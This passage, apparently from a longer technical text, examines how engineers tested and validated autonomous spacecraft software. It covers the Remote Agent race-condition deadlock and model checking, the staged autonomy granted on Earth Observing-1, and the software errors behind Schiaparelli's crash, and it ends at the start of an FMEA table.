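At 11:04 on Monday 17 May, Pacific time, telemetry confirmed that the Remote Agent was running. Over the next 20 hours, it planned its activities, made a new plan when a simulated fault kept the camera switched on, turned the spacecraft to photograph asteroids, and started the ion engine. Around 7:00 on Tuesday, the team realised that the Remote Agent had not sent the command to stop the engine.

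The executive was stuck, but the rest of the Remote Agent and the spacecraft were healthy. The team sent the executive low-level commands to collect information, then ended the run with about 70% of the validation objectives met. One display tool gave a misleading picture of the plan's state because its designers had not allowed for missing telemetry, but the team still found the cause of the problem with the executive by late Tuesday afternoon.

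They then wrote a six-hour scenario to cover the remaining objectives and tested it overnight on the Papabed, together with a repair. On Wednesday, the project's managers accepted the new scenario but decided not to send the repair because it had not been tested enough. The team also prepared a procedure that would still meet most of the objectives if the executive got stuck again.

The Remote Agent did not get stuck on Friday, but as the ion engine was starting, a message about the engine's condition was lost between the flight software and the Remote Agent. Without that confirmation, the Remote Agent stopped sending start-up commands, as it should have, but its record of the engine's state was wrong from then on. The error was harmless, and the run met the remaining objectives. Bernard and colleagues write that the team knew the Remote Agent was vulnerable to lost messages. Resending the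 readings regularly would have solved the problem, but the team had considered that beyond the scope of an experiment.

### A signal that arrived at the wrong moment

The executive ran several tasks at once by switching the processor between them. Two of these tasks took turns, each signaling the other and then waiting for a signal back. A task might be busy when its signal arrived, so the software kept a counter that went up by one with every signal. Before sleeping, the task compared the counter with the value it had noted earlier. If the counter had risen, the task kept working; otherwise it slept until the next signal.

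The check and the decision to sleep were separate steps, and the processor could switch tasks between them. The table uses invented counter values to show what happened when it did.

| Step | Task A | Task B | A's counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compares the counter (7) with its note (7) and finds nothing new | Ready to signal A | 7 |
| 2 | Paused, about to go to sleep | Signals A, which is not yet asleep, so the signal wakes nobody | 8 |
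| 3 | Still paused | Goes to sleep until A signals back | 8 |
| 4 | Resumes and goes to sleep, relying on the check in step 1 | Asleep | 8 |
| 5 | Waits for B | Waits for A | 8 |

This is a deadlock, in which each task waits for something that only the other can provide. It happened only because B signalled between A's check and its sleep. If B had signalled before step 1, A would have seen the higher counter and stayed awake, and a signal after step 4 would have woken A.

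Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on the order in which the tasks run. The usual fix is a critical section, a stretch of code during which the processor cannot switch tasks. Nayak and colleagues attribute the deadlock to the lack of a critical section around the check and the sleep.

### Why the ground tests did not find it

*Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), a news release from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, quotes computer scientist Nicola Muscettola as saying that the team ran the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the bug. He does not explain what counted as a run. The formal tests total roughly 3,400 if each repetition counts separately, but about 1,600 of those tested only the planner, on workstations. If Muscettola was counting the formal tests, nearly half of his runs could not have triggered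 a deadlock in the executive.

The other runs were also weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose the gap between the check and the sleep lasted a millisecond, and B's signal was equally likely to arrive at any moment in a ten-second period. Each exchange would then have a 1 in 10,000 chance of deadlock, and there would be a 74% chance that 3,000 exchanges would all succeed. In practice, arrival times are not random, and the same tasks on the same processor might put the signal two milliseconds after the gap every time. A million runs would then succeed too, yet a slightly different workload on the spacecraft could move the signal into the gap.

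Havelund and colleagues explain the ground results similarly. The testers did not control the order in which tasks ran, and that order is very sensitive to the operating system and to whatever else the processor is doing. The tests therefore varied the goals and faults in many ways but may have repeated a few task orders.

Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a third task of ten steps raises this to about 5.5 trillion. Trying to observe the fault can also change the timing. Henderson's *Chasing Races* describes bugs that vanish when a programmer adds logging or attaches a debugger.

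When a timing fault appears in testing, engineers may be unable to reproduce it. The computer on Mars Pathfinder, which landed in 1997, repeatedly reset itself because of a different timing fault. *Mars Rover Experience with Threads* recounts that JPL engineers later admitted they had seen one or two such resets before the flight but could not reproduce them. By contrast, the published accounts of the Remote Agent mention no earlier sign of the deadlock.

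Testers can also control the order in which code runs. Henderson describes how the developers of the database XTDB replaced the normal scheduler with their own, so they could run the same code in many different orders and check its properties each time. When a run fails, they can replay the exact order to study it. This method would have suited the Remote Agent's exchange of signals because a tester could have forced a task switch at every step, though it still covers only the orders that testers run.

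### What 300 hours could show

The deadlock did not occur in more than 300 hours of system-level testing on JPL's flight testbed. Havelund and colleagues report the hours but do not calculate a failure rate from them. By the rule of three, 300 clean hours put a 95% upper limit of about 3/300, or 0.01 per hour, on the rate of deadlocks. Over the 48 hours of the planned scenario, the chance of at least one could be as high as

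1 − exp(−0.01 × 48) = 38%.

The ground tests lasted more than six times as long as the planned flight, but they could not rule out a greater than one-in-three chance of deadlock. To rule out a chance above 1%, the team would have needed about 14,300 hours of testing without a deadlock, or almost 20 months of continuous running.

Even the 38% limit holds only if the tasks interleaved on the ground much as they did in flight. The same assumption mattered in the decision to fly again without the repair. According to Nayak and colleagues, experience on the ground suggested that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur in six hours. Combining the ground and flight records gives one deadlock in about 320 hours, or a 2% chance in six hours. The flight record alone gives one in 20 hours, or a 26% chance. One event is not enough to decide between these figures, but the lower one assumes that ground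 timing was representative, which the flight had just given reason to doubt.

The managers' decision was still reasonable. Controllers were watching the spacecraft and could stop the experiment, and a second deadlock would have meant missing only some of the remaining objectives. The repair had been through only one night of tests. The choice would have been much harder for a probe out of contact behind a moon, because a stuck executive could have left the engine running for hours.

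An independent program to cut off the engine, like the one in the probe example, would have limited the damage but left the executive stuck. Leahy and colleagues point out that a monitor can detect that a system no longer meets its requirements but cannot determine what the system should do next.

### Checking every order

Two years before the flight, another team at NASA had examined part of the executive with model checking, a method that does not depend on the order in which tasks happen to run. An engineer writes a simplified model of the program and a property it should always have. A tool then explores every state the model can reach, where a state is the value of every variable and the point each task has reached.

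The tool begins with the starting state and works out every state that could come next, whichever task runs. It does the same for each new state until there are no more to find. If the property fails in any state, the tool prints the sequence of steps that led there. In a model of the two tasks above, it would certainly reach the order shown in the table, however rarely a real processor produced it.

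This is feasible because many orders lead to the same state. Two tasks of ten steps can interleave in 184,756 ways, but they can be in only 121 combinations of positions, since each task has completed between zero and ten steps. Adding a third task raises the number of possible orders into the trillions, but the number of combinations only to 1,331. Variables multiply the number of states, however, and a counter that can rise forever makes it infinite, so the engineer has to simplify the program first.

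In April and May 1997, Havelund and colleagues used the model checker SPIN on the executive's core services, which kept tasks from interfering with one another. If one task needed the camera on and another needed it off, whichever claimed the camera first locked the setting it needed, and the lock was recorded in a table. A watchdog task compared the table with the spacecraft's actual condition. If a locked setting no longer held, perhaps because the camera had switched itself off, the watchdog had to stop the tasks that relied on that setting.

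The researchers checked two properties. Every task had to release its locks before it ended, and if a locked setting failed, every task that depended on it had to stop. They found five errors. Four came from tasks interleaving in unexpected ways, and the fifth only made the program repeat some work.

One of the errors violated the first property. The watchdog could interrupt a task while the task was releasing a lock, and the task would end with the lock still in place. The programmers had made each task release its locks whenever it was interrupted, but they had not protected the release itself from interruption.

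Another error had the same pattern as the later deadlock. The watchdog checked its event counters and went to sleep if there was nothing new. If a setting failed after the check but before the watchdog was asleep, the signal was lost and the failure went unnoticed. The researchers suggested putting the check and the sleep inside a critical section.

The search took at most 20 seconds for each version of the model and covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states. Writing the model took the researchers about 12 work-weeks, in which they reduced about 3,000 lines of the executive's Lisp code to 500 lines in SPIN's own language. Checking the properties took about another week. The executive's programmers thought they would probably not have found these errors otherwise, and said the study had also exposed a major design flaw.

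### A weekend with the source code

The researchers heard about the deadlock soon after it happened and offered to help. On Friday 21 May, the Remote Agent team gave them the executive's source code without saying where the fault was. The researchers set out to find it by Monday, before the people who knew the answer returned from mission control.

They split into two groups. The first read the code and picked out about 700 lines that looked suspicious. On Saturday, it passed these to the second group and explained how they worked, but did not say where it suspected the fault. By Sunday morning, the second group had written a model in Java, and a tool called Java PathFinder had translated it for SPIN, which found the deadlock that had occurred in flight.

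The exercise shows that the method could find this fault quickly once people were looking for it, but it is weaker evidence that a routine check before the flight would have found it. The researchers knew that the software had failed and that the failure involved an exchange of signals between the planner and the executive. Members of both groups also recognised the pattern from 1997, which helped them narrow the search. They already had a strong suspicion when they ran SPIN, and SPIN turned that suspicion into a definite sequence of steps.

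The Java tool was supposed to spare engineers from translating programs by hand, but the Remote Agent was written in Lisp, so the researchers still had to write the Java version themselves. Simplifying the code took only about two hours because they had already narrowed the problem to a small piece of it.

### Why the warning in 1997 did not help

Havelund and colleagues give two reasons why the earlier study did not prevent the failure. First, they wanted to evaluate model checking, not to validate the Remote Agent, and they had neither the assignment nor the staff to check the whole executive. Second, programmers wrote the faulty code after the study ended, so checking the 1997 version could not have found it.

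The study had still identified a mistake that programmers were likely to repeat. The team could have searched new code for every place where a task checked a counter and then slept, or required everyone to use a single function that did both inside a critical section. Either would have taken far less work than another 12 weeks of modelling. The published papers do not say whether anyone considered these options.

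The executive's language was meant to prevent such mistakes. In CoRecursive's *LISP in Space*, a podcast interview recorded decades later, Ron Garret, who was responsible for the executive, recalls designing the language so that its structure ruled out deadlocks. He also remembers a formal proof that its protections worked. The papers from the time support a more limited claim, since the 1997 study covered only part of the executive and found errors in it. An article quoted in a forum thread started by Sharkey attributes the deadlock to one of Garret's programmers, who had called a lower-level Lisp function that bypassed the language's protections. This account is second-hand but plausible. If it is right, a proof about the language would not have applied to the code that failed.

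The test plan had a similar gap. Bernard and colleagues write that formal testing concentrated on the Remote Agent's descriptions of the spacecraft and covered the underlying programs only as a side effect. They thought this reasonable for code that had run unchanged for years, but not for newer code. They recommended using formal methods to check the programs themselves. This would be expensive, but later missions could reuse them and share the cost.

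### What a simplified model can hide

Model checking covers every state of the model, but the model may differ from the program. In 1997, the researchers' model omitted most details that did not affect the lock table. Every error they found in the model was also in the Lisp code, but they did not prove that the model kept all of the code's errors, and they acknowledged that they might have removed some.

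To keep the number of states finite, the researchers simplified the event counter in the 1999 model so that it returned to 0 after 2. If three signals arrived between two checks, the model's counter would look unchanged, although the real one would have risen by three. Checking the model could therefore report a deadlock that the program would avoid, or miss what the program would do next.

They later built a tool that simplified Java programs more safely. It could replace the counters with true-or-false statements, such as whether a task's note equalled the current count. When a signal arrived and the tool could not tell whether such a statement was now true, the model checker explored both possibilities. The simplified program kept all the real program's behaviour but could add impossible behaviour, so an engineer might have to deal with false alarms.

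A model, like a simulator, also leaves out any external problem its builders did not think of. For example, a model in which every message arrives would never have shown Friday's lost message.

Controllers that learn are harder to check. The difficulty in the executive came from a limited number of tasks taking discrete steps. A neural network that steers a spacecraft, like one that engineers later flew in orbit, takes continuous sensor readings, so no tool can list all its possible inputs. Engineers would have to prove properties that hold across whole ranges of inputs, then combine the proof with a model of how the spacecraft moves in response. They would have to repeat the proof each time they retrained the network.

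In 2024, Leahy and colleagues still described verifying decisions made by opaque AI components as an unsolved problem. They noted that such systems can be huge and change over time, and that assumptions about the data they will receive are very likely to be wrong. In 2026, Hobbs and colleagues described a development cycle for learned controllers that also relies on tests.

Engineers can still use model checking on the ordinary software around a learned component. They can assume the component may produce any output at any time, then check whether the surrounding program always blocks the dangerous ones. For example, they could show that the engine stops after its longest permitted burn whatever the network outputs. They don't need to understand the network to do this, but the check can't show that the network will command a useful burn.

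## Earth Observing-1: giving software authority in steps

The Remote Agent controlled a spacecraft for only part of one week. In 2003, NASA's Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment put software with a similar structure on Earth Observing-1, a satellite that photographed the ground, and operators kept using the software for more than 12 years. It examined images on board for events such as eruptions, floods and melting ice, then changed the satellite's schedule to take more pictures of them. If the software detected a flood in a dry riverbed, the satellite could photograph the river five times every 16 days instead of once.

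Although the satellite orbited only 705 km above Earth, ground stations could reach it just about eight times a day, for ten minutes at a time, so it was out of contact about 94% of the time. The short contacts still let the team check what the software had done, send corrections, and give it more authority as their confidence grew.

### Three layers on a satellite already in orbit

The top layer was a planner called CASPER, which scheduled activities such as taking a picture and took tens of minutes to respond to a change. Below it, an executive called SCL broke each activity into commands and reacted within seconds. The satellite's original flight software carried out the commands, and its fault protection could reject dangerous ones or put the satellite into a safe mode to wait for help from the ground.

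The satellite had finished its one-year main mission before the experiment began. *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005) reports over 5,000 successful observations against an original target of 1,000. But the mission had cost more than $100 million, and the team had little time or money for testing. *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent* (Cichy, Chien and colleagues, 2004) explains that the team therefore concentrated on whether the software could endanger the satellite, since they could tolerate a missed picture.

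Because the satellite was already in operation, the team had three years of records of how people operated it. They had the planner produce commands for old requests and compared them with the commands operators had sent. If two commands came out in a different order, the planner's model of the satellite might lack a rule. They also fed recorded sensor readings into the software. Replay has limits, but it can reveal mistakes in a model, and the team used it for that purpose.

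### Clearing a version for flight

In *Validating the Autonomous Science Agent*, written before the flight, Chien, Cichy and colleagues described each week-long test case with 38 parameters, such as the position of an instrument cover or the length of an observation. With only two values per parameter, there would be about 270 billion combinations. They planned to use the all-pairs method from the Remote Agent tests, which would need fewer than 100 cases. The later list of test cases by Cichy and colleagues has no all-pairs set. It includes the expected scenario, random variations on it, and cases in which the simulator changed conditions during the run.

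In six months, the test computers simulated over six years of operations, or about 310 week-long cases. A version could fly only after running for a set time on each kind of rig without an identified failure. The last column below applies the rule of three to those times, on the generous assumption that each rig matched the satellite perfectly.

| Rig | Required time without a failure | 95% upper limit on the chance of failure in one week |
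|---|---|---|
| Workstations, faster than real time | 1 year | 6% |
| Single-board computers with the flight operating system | 1 month | 50% |
| Testbeds with the flight processor and flight software | 1 week | 95% |

The workstations gave the tightest limit, but they had a different processor and operating system from the spacecraft, so they could test the models but not the timing. The most realistic rigs ran only in real time, and a week without failures on them could not rule out near-certain failure during the first week in orbit.

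The team used two main oracles on the cheaper rigs. A simulator checked each run against the planner's own model, so it could repeat the model's errors. A safety monitor read only the commands and compared them with the satellite's safety rules. Its developers built it without knowing the planner's or the executive's model.

### Adding one function at a time

The team then switched on the software's functions in orbit over about a year. The table combines the dates from Cichy and colleagues with the account in *Mission Operations with Autonomy* (Rabideau, Chien and colleagues, 2004).

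| Date | New step | How operators supervised it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2003 | Cloud detection on board | The software could not yet command the satellite |
| May 2003 | The link to the flight software, then the executive | Operators watched simple commands during contacts |
| July 2003 | Commands that the planner and executive had produced on the ground | Operators included them in the normal daily upload |
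| October 2003 | Planner and executive on board, with simple goals | Operators watched during a series of contacts |
| January 2004 | A whole observation, from turning the satellite to erasing the stored picture | Operators watched the imaging at first, then let the whole sequence run out of contact |
| April 2004 | Image analysis that could request new observations | Operators checked telemetry and logs afterwards |

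Rabideau and colleagues write that the team added each layer as confidence grew, but they do not say how many successes would justify adding the next. The team had more exact rules for clearing new versions of the software than for extending its authority.

The original plan also included a shadow mode, in which the planner and executive would run on the satellite while operators inspected their commands on the ground and a software switch blocked those commands. Cichy and colleagues don't list this step among their milestones. The July 2003 test supplied some of the same evidence, since operators could inspect the commands before sending them. But it couldn't show how the planner would run on the satellite's own processor, which soon caused trouble.

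Telemetry gave operators only a summary of what the planner did. Each packet held 248 bytes, which covered the planner's health, its latest change to the schedule, and any reading that differed from its predicted value. It did not include the alternatives to that change. Operators could also request detailed logs, but recorded data took about a day to reach them. While in contact with the spacecraft, they could send their own commands, block commands from the new software, or shut it down and return to conventional control.

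### One hazard and four safeguards

Specialists on each part of the satellite listed ways the new software might damage it. For each hazard, they proposed safeguards in the operators' procedures, the planner, the executive and the flight software. In *Safe Agents in Space* (2005), Tran, Chien and colleagues write that the team added every safeguard it could with reasonable effort.

One hazard was an instrument overheating because the software left it on. Hyperion, the camera whose images the software analysed, could stay on for at most 19 minutes. The planner was supposed to schedule the "off" command within that time, but suppose someone had mistyped the limit as 91 minutes. The planner could then produce a dangerous schedule that looked correct to it. There were three further chances to prevent the damage:

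- Operators could look for an "off" command within 19 minutes of each "on" command, provided they saw the schedule before it ran.
- The executive timed how long the instrument had been on and switched it off if the limit passed.
- The flight software shut the instrument down if it stayed on too long, and also monitored its temperature.

With these safeguards working, the typing error might spoil an observation but would not overheat the camera. The operators' check was the least reliable safeguard for unobserved operation, because the planner could change its schedule after the operators lost contact.

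The other checks were valuable only to the extent that they failed independently. If the planner, executive and flight software each missed one dangerous schedule in 100, and their errors were independent, all three would miss one in a million. But the team generated some of the executive's checks automatically from the planner's model. This kept the two consistent, but it could also copy a wrong limit from the planner to the executive. If the executive missed every schedule that the planner missed, all three would miss one in 10,000. Cichy and colleagues do not say whether the overheating rule was generated this way.

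The flight software's protection was older and separate, so it was the best defence against a shared modelling error. But the team knew it was not foolproof and tried to keep dangerous commands from reaching it.

### Errors that made the software too cautious

Tran and colleagues report that errors in the models were the most common type of anomaly, though they do not give a total number of anomalies. Many of these errors went undetected in testing because the team's simulators were built on wrong assumptions about the satellite.

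In July 2004, the executive did not start sending pictures to Earth because a rule required the transmitter's voltage and current to be in a range they reached only after the transmitter came on. Ground tests missed the error because the testbed had no transmitter and its simulator always supplied the "on" values. Operators started the transmission themselves, and the team deleted the rule. Recorded telemetry should have contained the "off" values, so replaying it with the rule in place might have exposed the error before flight.

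The executive also did not erase the stored pictures, because the transmission had not finished, and this second check preserved the data. Layering had helped similarly that April, when a bug in the flight software's clock code made a successful image-processing step look like a failure. The planner had already committed to an analysis that depended on that step, but the executive blocked it. The planner then removed another analysis due an hour later. In February 2005, a busy processor failed to register that an instrument cover had closed, and the executive sent the "close" command again, which did no harm.

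Human intervention caused a different problem in January 2005. Operators switched on the transmitter for an unscheduled contact, which conflicted with the planner's schedule for switching it on later. The planner resolved the conflict by deleting the next scheduled contact, and did not restore it after the operators switched the transmitter off. The team removed the rule that had created the conflict. Losing one contact was an inconvenience for a satellite with eight a day, but a distant probe might wait weeks for another, so its designers would need to protect contacts from this kind of deletion.

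In all four cases, the software did too little or repeated a safe action. Flights tend to expose rules that are too strict, because someone notices when an expected activity does not happen, but a missing safety rule may leave no sign until the satellite enters the dangerous situation.

### Two failures outside the planned checks

Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, in *Lessons Learned from Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment*, describe two more serious anomalies, both of which began out of contact.

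In November 2003, the satellite's data recorder switched off near the end of an observation. In ground tests, the processor had run at 80% of capacity at that point, but in flight it reached 100%, which left no time for a background task that checked memory for errors. After eight seconds without that task, the flight software shut the recorder down, although such a short delay was harmless. The documentation did not mention this response, and the team took two and a half weeks to find it by reading the code. They then changed the response to record an error message. Reading the fault-protection code before the flight, or using a testbed that reproduced the processor's load, could have revealed the danger.

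The planner crashed in January 2005, while the satellite was apparently idle. A fault response restarted the processor that ran the new software, and the satellite returned to conventional control. The team could not reproduce the crash on the ground, so they reviewed every change in the latest version. They found that a new routine for summarising science data had been writing into the planner's memory.

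By then the team had stopped repeating the full set of tests for each version and tested only the parts they had changed, because months of testing had found little. This saves time when a change has only local effects, but a routine that overwrites another program's memory can cause a failure anywhere. Memory protection, which stops one program from writing into another's memory, would have been a more reliable defence than guessing which scenarios to test.

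The layered checks were unlikely to prevent either failure because they tested whether commands were safe, and these failures came from programs sharing processor time and memory. But running the new software on the recorder's processor instead of the satellite's main one limited the consequences. The team had agreed to resume autonomous operations after three weeks in the first case and two in the second, even if they had not found the cause. They could accept the risk because a recurrence seemed unlikely to destroy the satellite.

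### What the steps could and could not establish

By April 2005, the software had taken more than 1,500 pictures and run for up to three weeks without a break. The flight operations team had adopted it for routine use. Chien says in Space.com's *Autonomous Software Improves Data Flow* that annual mission costs fell from $3.6 million to $1.6 million after its introduction.

Chien and colleagues mention no damage to the satellite. If each picture counts as an independent trial, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one in 500 on the chance of damage per picture. At the satellite's rate of about 16 pictures a day, that would still allow one damaging error a month. The true risk was probably much lower. However, the record covered several versions of the software, so the limit does not strictly apply to the latest one.

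Giving the software authority in stages gave the team evidence from the satellite in orbit, which ground tests could not provide. Adding one function at a time also made the cause of a failure easier to find. But the team needed a satellite that could survive early mistakes and a link for sending corrections. Uploading a major new version took three weeks, and in the meantime operators often had to work around known faults.

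The early steps also have to resemble the later ones. For the probe bound for a distant moon, engineers could let the software control short course corrections while they watched, then allow longer burns out of contact. These burns would test the engine commands and fault responses, but not in the dust near the moon. The arrival burn would still be a first attempt, and planetary landers have the same difficulty.

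### Measuring trust before increasing it

Hobbs and colleagues (2022) proposed readiness levels to help teams decide how much authority an autonomous spacecraft should have. Teams rate a system on two nine-point scales, one for technical maturity and one for how much trust people can reasonably place in it. They could put a mission at risk by trusting immature technology too much, or waste a mature system by trusting it too little.

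The two scales usefully separate a system's ability from people's willingness to rely on it. On Earth Observing-1, some developers became more cautious as the experiment continued, while members of the operations team were often more willing to use the software aggressively. Both groups had seen the same flights, so a trust rating could have depended heavily on whom an assessor asked. Neither scale gives a failure rate.

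*A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification* (2025) builds on these levels in a proposal for lunar construction. Autonomous machines would be deployed in phases, and metrics would determine when they could advance. The first machines would probably work alone, so the worst outcome would be losing the machine. Later ones might work near habitats and astronauts. The Earth Observing-1 team mainly increased what its software could do, but in this proposal the harm an error could cause also increases from phase to phase.

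The proposal draws on experience with self-driving cars, aviation, the International Space Station, satellite rendezvous and Mars rovers. These precedents make phased deployment plausible, but the construction mission is still in development and has not yet shown that success in one phase predicts safe behaviour in the next. Operating a machine alone does not test whether it is safe around astronauts.

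Operators can also adjust the software's authority during a mission. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy* (2025) describes a system in which a supervisor sets safety limits on a learned spacecraft controller and can override it with scripted commands.

### When earlier results expire

A spacecraft that adapts in flight might pass every phase, receive full authority in the first month, and behave differently by the tenth. Engineers would therefore have to keep validating it throughout the mission.

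Earth Observing-1 provides limited evidence for this argument. The planner crashed in January 2005, after about a year of autonomous operations and 800 pictures, because of a change in a new version of the software. But people had made that change on the ground, and they used their list of changes to find the fault. They had also trained the image classifiers before sending them to the satellite. The experiment did not test software that rewrites its own rules between contacts. Such software would leave no list of changes unless its designers made it keep one.

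The planner reported differences between its predictions and the satellite's telemetry, and the team used these reports to reconstruct what had happened in flight. Engineers could also count the differences over time to continue validating the planner in operation. A rising count would indicate that the planner's model no longer matched the satellite, but a steady count would be evidence only about situations the satellite had already encountered.

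## Mars and Moon landers that met conditions missing from their simulations

The Earth Observing-1 team could try one function in orbit, check the results, and then add another, but a planetary lander has to complete its whole descent on its first try. Radio signals take minutes to travel between Mars and Earth, so controllers cannot intervene in a descent that lasts about six minutes. The lander's own software has to release the parachute and start and stop the engines at the right times.

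The European Space Agency lost its Schiaparelli lander on Mars in 2016, and the Japanese company ispace lost landers on the Moon in 2023 and 2025. Schiaparelli and the 2023 lander had working hardware, but their software miscalculated their altitude in conditions that the engineers' simulations had left out. After the 2023 loss, ispace improved its software and simulations, but it lost the 2025 lander to a sensor problem.

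### Simulating the descent thousands of times

Nowhere on Earth combines the thin air of Mars with its weak gravity, so engineers test a landing in parts, such as by opening a parachute in a wind tunnel or firing the engines on a test stand. But the parts affect one another in flight, and a parachute that opens violently can disturb the sensors later used to control the engines. According to *EXOMARS 2016*, the public report of ESA's inquiry (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), only a simulator could assess Schiaparelli's whole landing before the flight. It combined models of the atmosphere, capsule, parachute, sensors, engines and guidance software.

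Engineers use such a simulator for Monte Carlo analysis. They give each uncertain quantity, such as wind speed or air density, a range of possible values and a probability for each. They then simulate thousands of descents, each with values drawn at random according to those probabilities. The share of simulated descents that fail is an estimate of the chance of failure. Engineers also use the results to set design margins, such as the fastest rotation the sensors must be able to measure.

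Suppose a lander has a sensor that can measure rotation of up to 150 degrees a second. In the simulator, the angle of the parachute lines adds between 0 and 100 degrees a second when the parachute opens, and wind adds between 0 and 60, with every value in each range equally likely. About 8 in 1,000 simulated descents exceed the sensor's limit, so the engineers choose a sensor that can measure 180 degrees a second. Every simulated descent then passes, because the simulator can never produce more than 160.

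Suppose that a real parachute also pulses wider and narrower as it fills with air, which adds between 0 and 80 degrees a second, and that the model omits this. The true chance of exceeding the new sensor's limit is 7.5%. After a million clean runs, the rule of three would give an upper bound of three in a million, but only for the simulated parachute. A billion more runs would not reveal the problem because none of them would include the pulsing.

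### From an opening parachute to a negative altitude

ESA built Schiaparelli to test landing technology before a rover mission planned for 2020. On 19 October 2016, the capsule entered the atmosphere of Mars and opened its parachute at about twice the speed of sound, within the predicted range. As the parachute filled, the capsule swung back and forth about two and a half times a second. It briefly rotated faster than its inertial measurement unit, which tracks rotation and acceleration, could measure.

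Engineers call a sensor in this state saturated. Its readings show only that the rotation rate has reached or exceeded the sensor's maximum, and this unit set a flag to mark them. The guidance software tracked the capsule's orientation by adding up its rotation over time, and while the flag was on, the software added rotation at the maximum rate.

The flag stayed on for about a second, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016). The capsule was swinging back and forth during that time, but the software added up the motion as fast rotation in one direction. This produced an error of about 165 degrees, so the software calculated that the capsule was almost upside down. The project team had believed the flag would last only 15 milliseconds, which at the same rate would have produced an error of about 2.5 degrees.

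The table follows the error through the rest of the descent, using the times in Tolker-Nielsen's report.

| Time (UTC) | What happened | What the software calculated |
|---|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | The parachute began to open, and the rotation soon saturated the sensor | An orientation wrong by about 165 degrees |
| 14:46:19 | The radar came on and measured distance correctly | An altitude below the ground, once it combined distance and orientation |
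| 14:46:46 | The software accepted the radar readings after a failed consistency check | An altitude low enough to release the parachute |
| 14:46:49 | The parachute and back shell separated | Still a negative altitude |
| 14:46:51 | The engines started | An energy low enough to stop them |
| 14:46:54 | The engines stopped about 3.7 km up | A completed landing |
| 14:47:28 | The lander hit the ground at about 150 metres a second | |

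The radar measured the distance to the ground along the capsule's own axis. The software calculated the altitude by multiplying this distance by the cosine of the capsule's tilt. For a tilt of 165 degrees, the cosine is about −0.97, so a distance of 5 km would give an altitude of about −4.8 km.

The software compared the radar readings with its inertial estimates, and the comparison failed for more than five seconds. But the designers had reasoned that the lander could not land without radar, so they programmed the software to use the readings anyway after a time limit. They had not considered that the orientation might be wrong.

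The rule for stopping Schiaparelli's engines depended on the lander's energy, calculated from its altitude and speed. On Mars, an altitude of −3.6 km corresponds to about −13,000 joules of potential energy per kilogram. Even a descent at 100 metres a second adds only 5,000 joules of kinetic energy per kilogram, so the total was far below the threshold for landing. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017) reports that the engines ran for 3 seconds instead of 30.

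Within five weeks of the crash, ESA reproduced this behaviour by feeding the erroneous information into simulations of the control system. Even with a poor parachute model, engineers could have run a similar test before launch if they had asked what one second of saturated readings would do.

### Why nobody had specified a response to saturation

The inquiry board identified four root causes:

- The parachute model was not conservative enough, so the team expected much less rotation than the capsule met.
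- The saturation flag lasted too long, and the guidance software handled saturation badly.
- Engineers had done too little to analyse faults and worst cases, and to make the design robust against them.
- The project had managed its subcontractors poorly and accepted the sensor without recording how long its flag lasted.

Schiaparelli's parachute model left out the canopy's pulsing and sideways movement. The board concluded that pulsing alone could explain the fast rotation. When engineers at JPL simulated the parachute with their own more detailed model, a substantial number of Monte Carlo runs exceeded the sensor's limit. They already had wind-tunnel results and experience from earlier flights, so the physics missing from the simulator used to set Schiaparelli's margins was known.

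Because the team expected rotation to stay well below the limit, it did not treat saturation as a risk, and nobody specified how the guidance software should handle it. Yet in at least one Monte Carlo run before the flight, rotation about a single axis exceeded 150 degrees a second. Tolker-Nielsen criticises the team for not following up that run with a worst-case analysis, in which engineers set the most influential quantities to their worst plausible values at the same time instead of relying on random draws to combine them.

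A worst-case analysis can still miss a condition that the model leaves out. For the invented lander, the simulator's worst case is a rotation of 160 degrees a second, which the sensor can handle. The board also recommended a cruder test, in which engineers apply an oscillating force of varying size and direction to the simulated parachute line without having to explain its source. By increasing the force until the landing fails, they would learn that rotation above 180 degrees a second is fatal, and could then ask parachute specialists whether the lander might spin that fast.

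Engineers could also have found the problem in hardware tests. The test bench included a version of the inertial sensor, but they used it only to check wiring and the signs of its readings. The bench could not feed it simulated motion, so closed-loop tests relied on a mathematical model of the sensor. The main contractor had written that model, although the board thought the sensor's supplier was better placed to write it. Nobody tested the delivered sensor in saturation until after the crash, when investigators ran it beyond its limit and found that it worked normally. A simple bench test of that kind could have measured how long the flag lasted.

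After the first Ariane 5 flight failed in 1996, ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* had already called for closed-loop tests with realistic input data and as much real equipment as technically feasible.

Testing with more realistic hardware would not always have helped. The project had cancelled a high-altitude drop test of the parachute on Earth. The board confirmed that this test could not have revealed the problem, because the parachute would have stayed below the speed of sound and the violent motion becomes severe only at around twice that speed.

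The flight software performed as specified. It even reproduced a sign error in the rotation, which came from an incomplete requirement and did not affect the outcome. Verification could therefore have succeeded completely without preventing the crash.

Shortages of money and time also affected the analysis. The project was constantly short of funds and gave up its backup electronics partway through development. Launch opportunities for Mars come only every 26 months, and Tolker-Nielsen writes that the pressure to meet the 2016 date made shortcuts in planning for faults more likely.

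### Checks against impossible values

Some of the values the software calculated were physically impossible. A capsule hanging steadily from an open parachute cannot be upside down, and the software could have detected this error more than 80 seconds before it released the parachute. The radar started receiving echoes from the ground 30 seconds before the release, which it could not have done while pointing at the sky. The negative altitude was available for at least eight seconds. Tolker-Nielsen recommends checking for all of these, as well as for sudden changes in altitude and large departures from the expected timeline.

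Such checks help only if the software has a safe alternative. Schiaparelli's software had detected that the radar and inertial data disagreed, but it was programmed to keep using both. The board suggested a fallback in which the software would discard the orientation estimate and use the radar to work out the lander's tilt. It thought this might have allowed the lander to reach the ground safely. Engineers would have had to test the fallback as carefully as the normal landing, which would have been difficult for a project already taking shortcuts.

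### Listing the ways a part can fail

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a standard way to find gaps in how a design handles faults. Engineers list the components and the ways each one can fail, then record each failure's effect on the whole system, how it would be detected, and what should happen next. A longer version also ranks the failures by severity. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* refers spacecraft developers to a European standard for FMEA from 2009, seven years before Schiaparelli flew.

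Here is part of an FMEA for the rotation sensor on the invented lander.

| Way to fail | Effect on the landing | Detection | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
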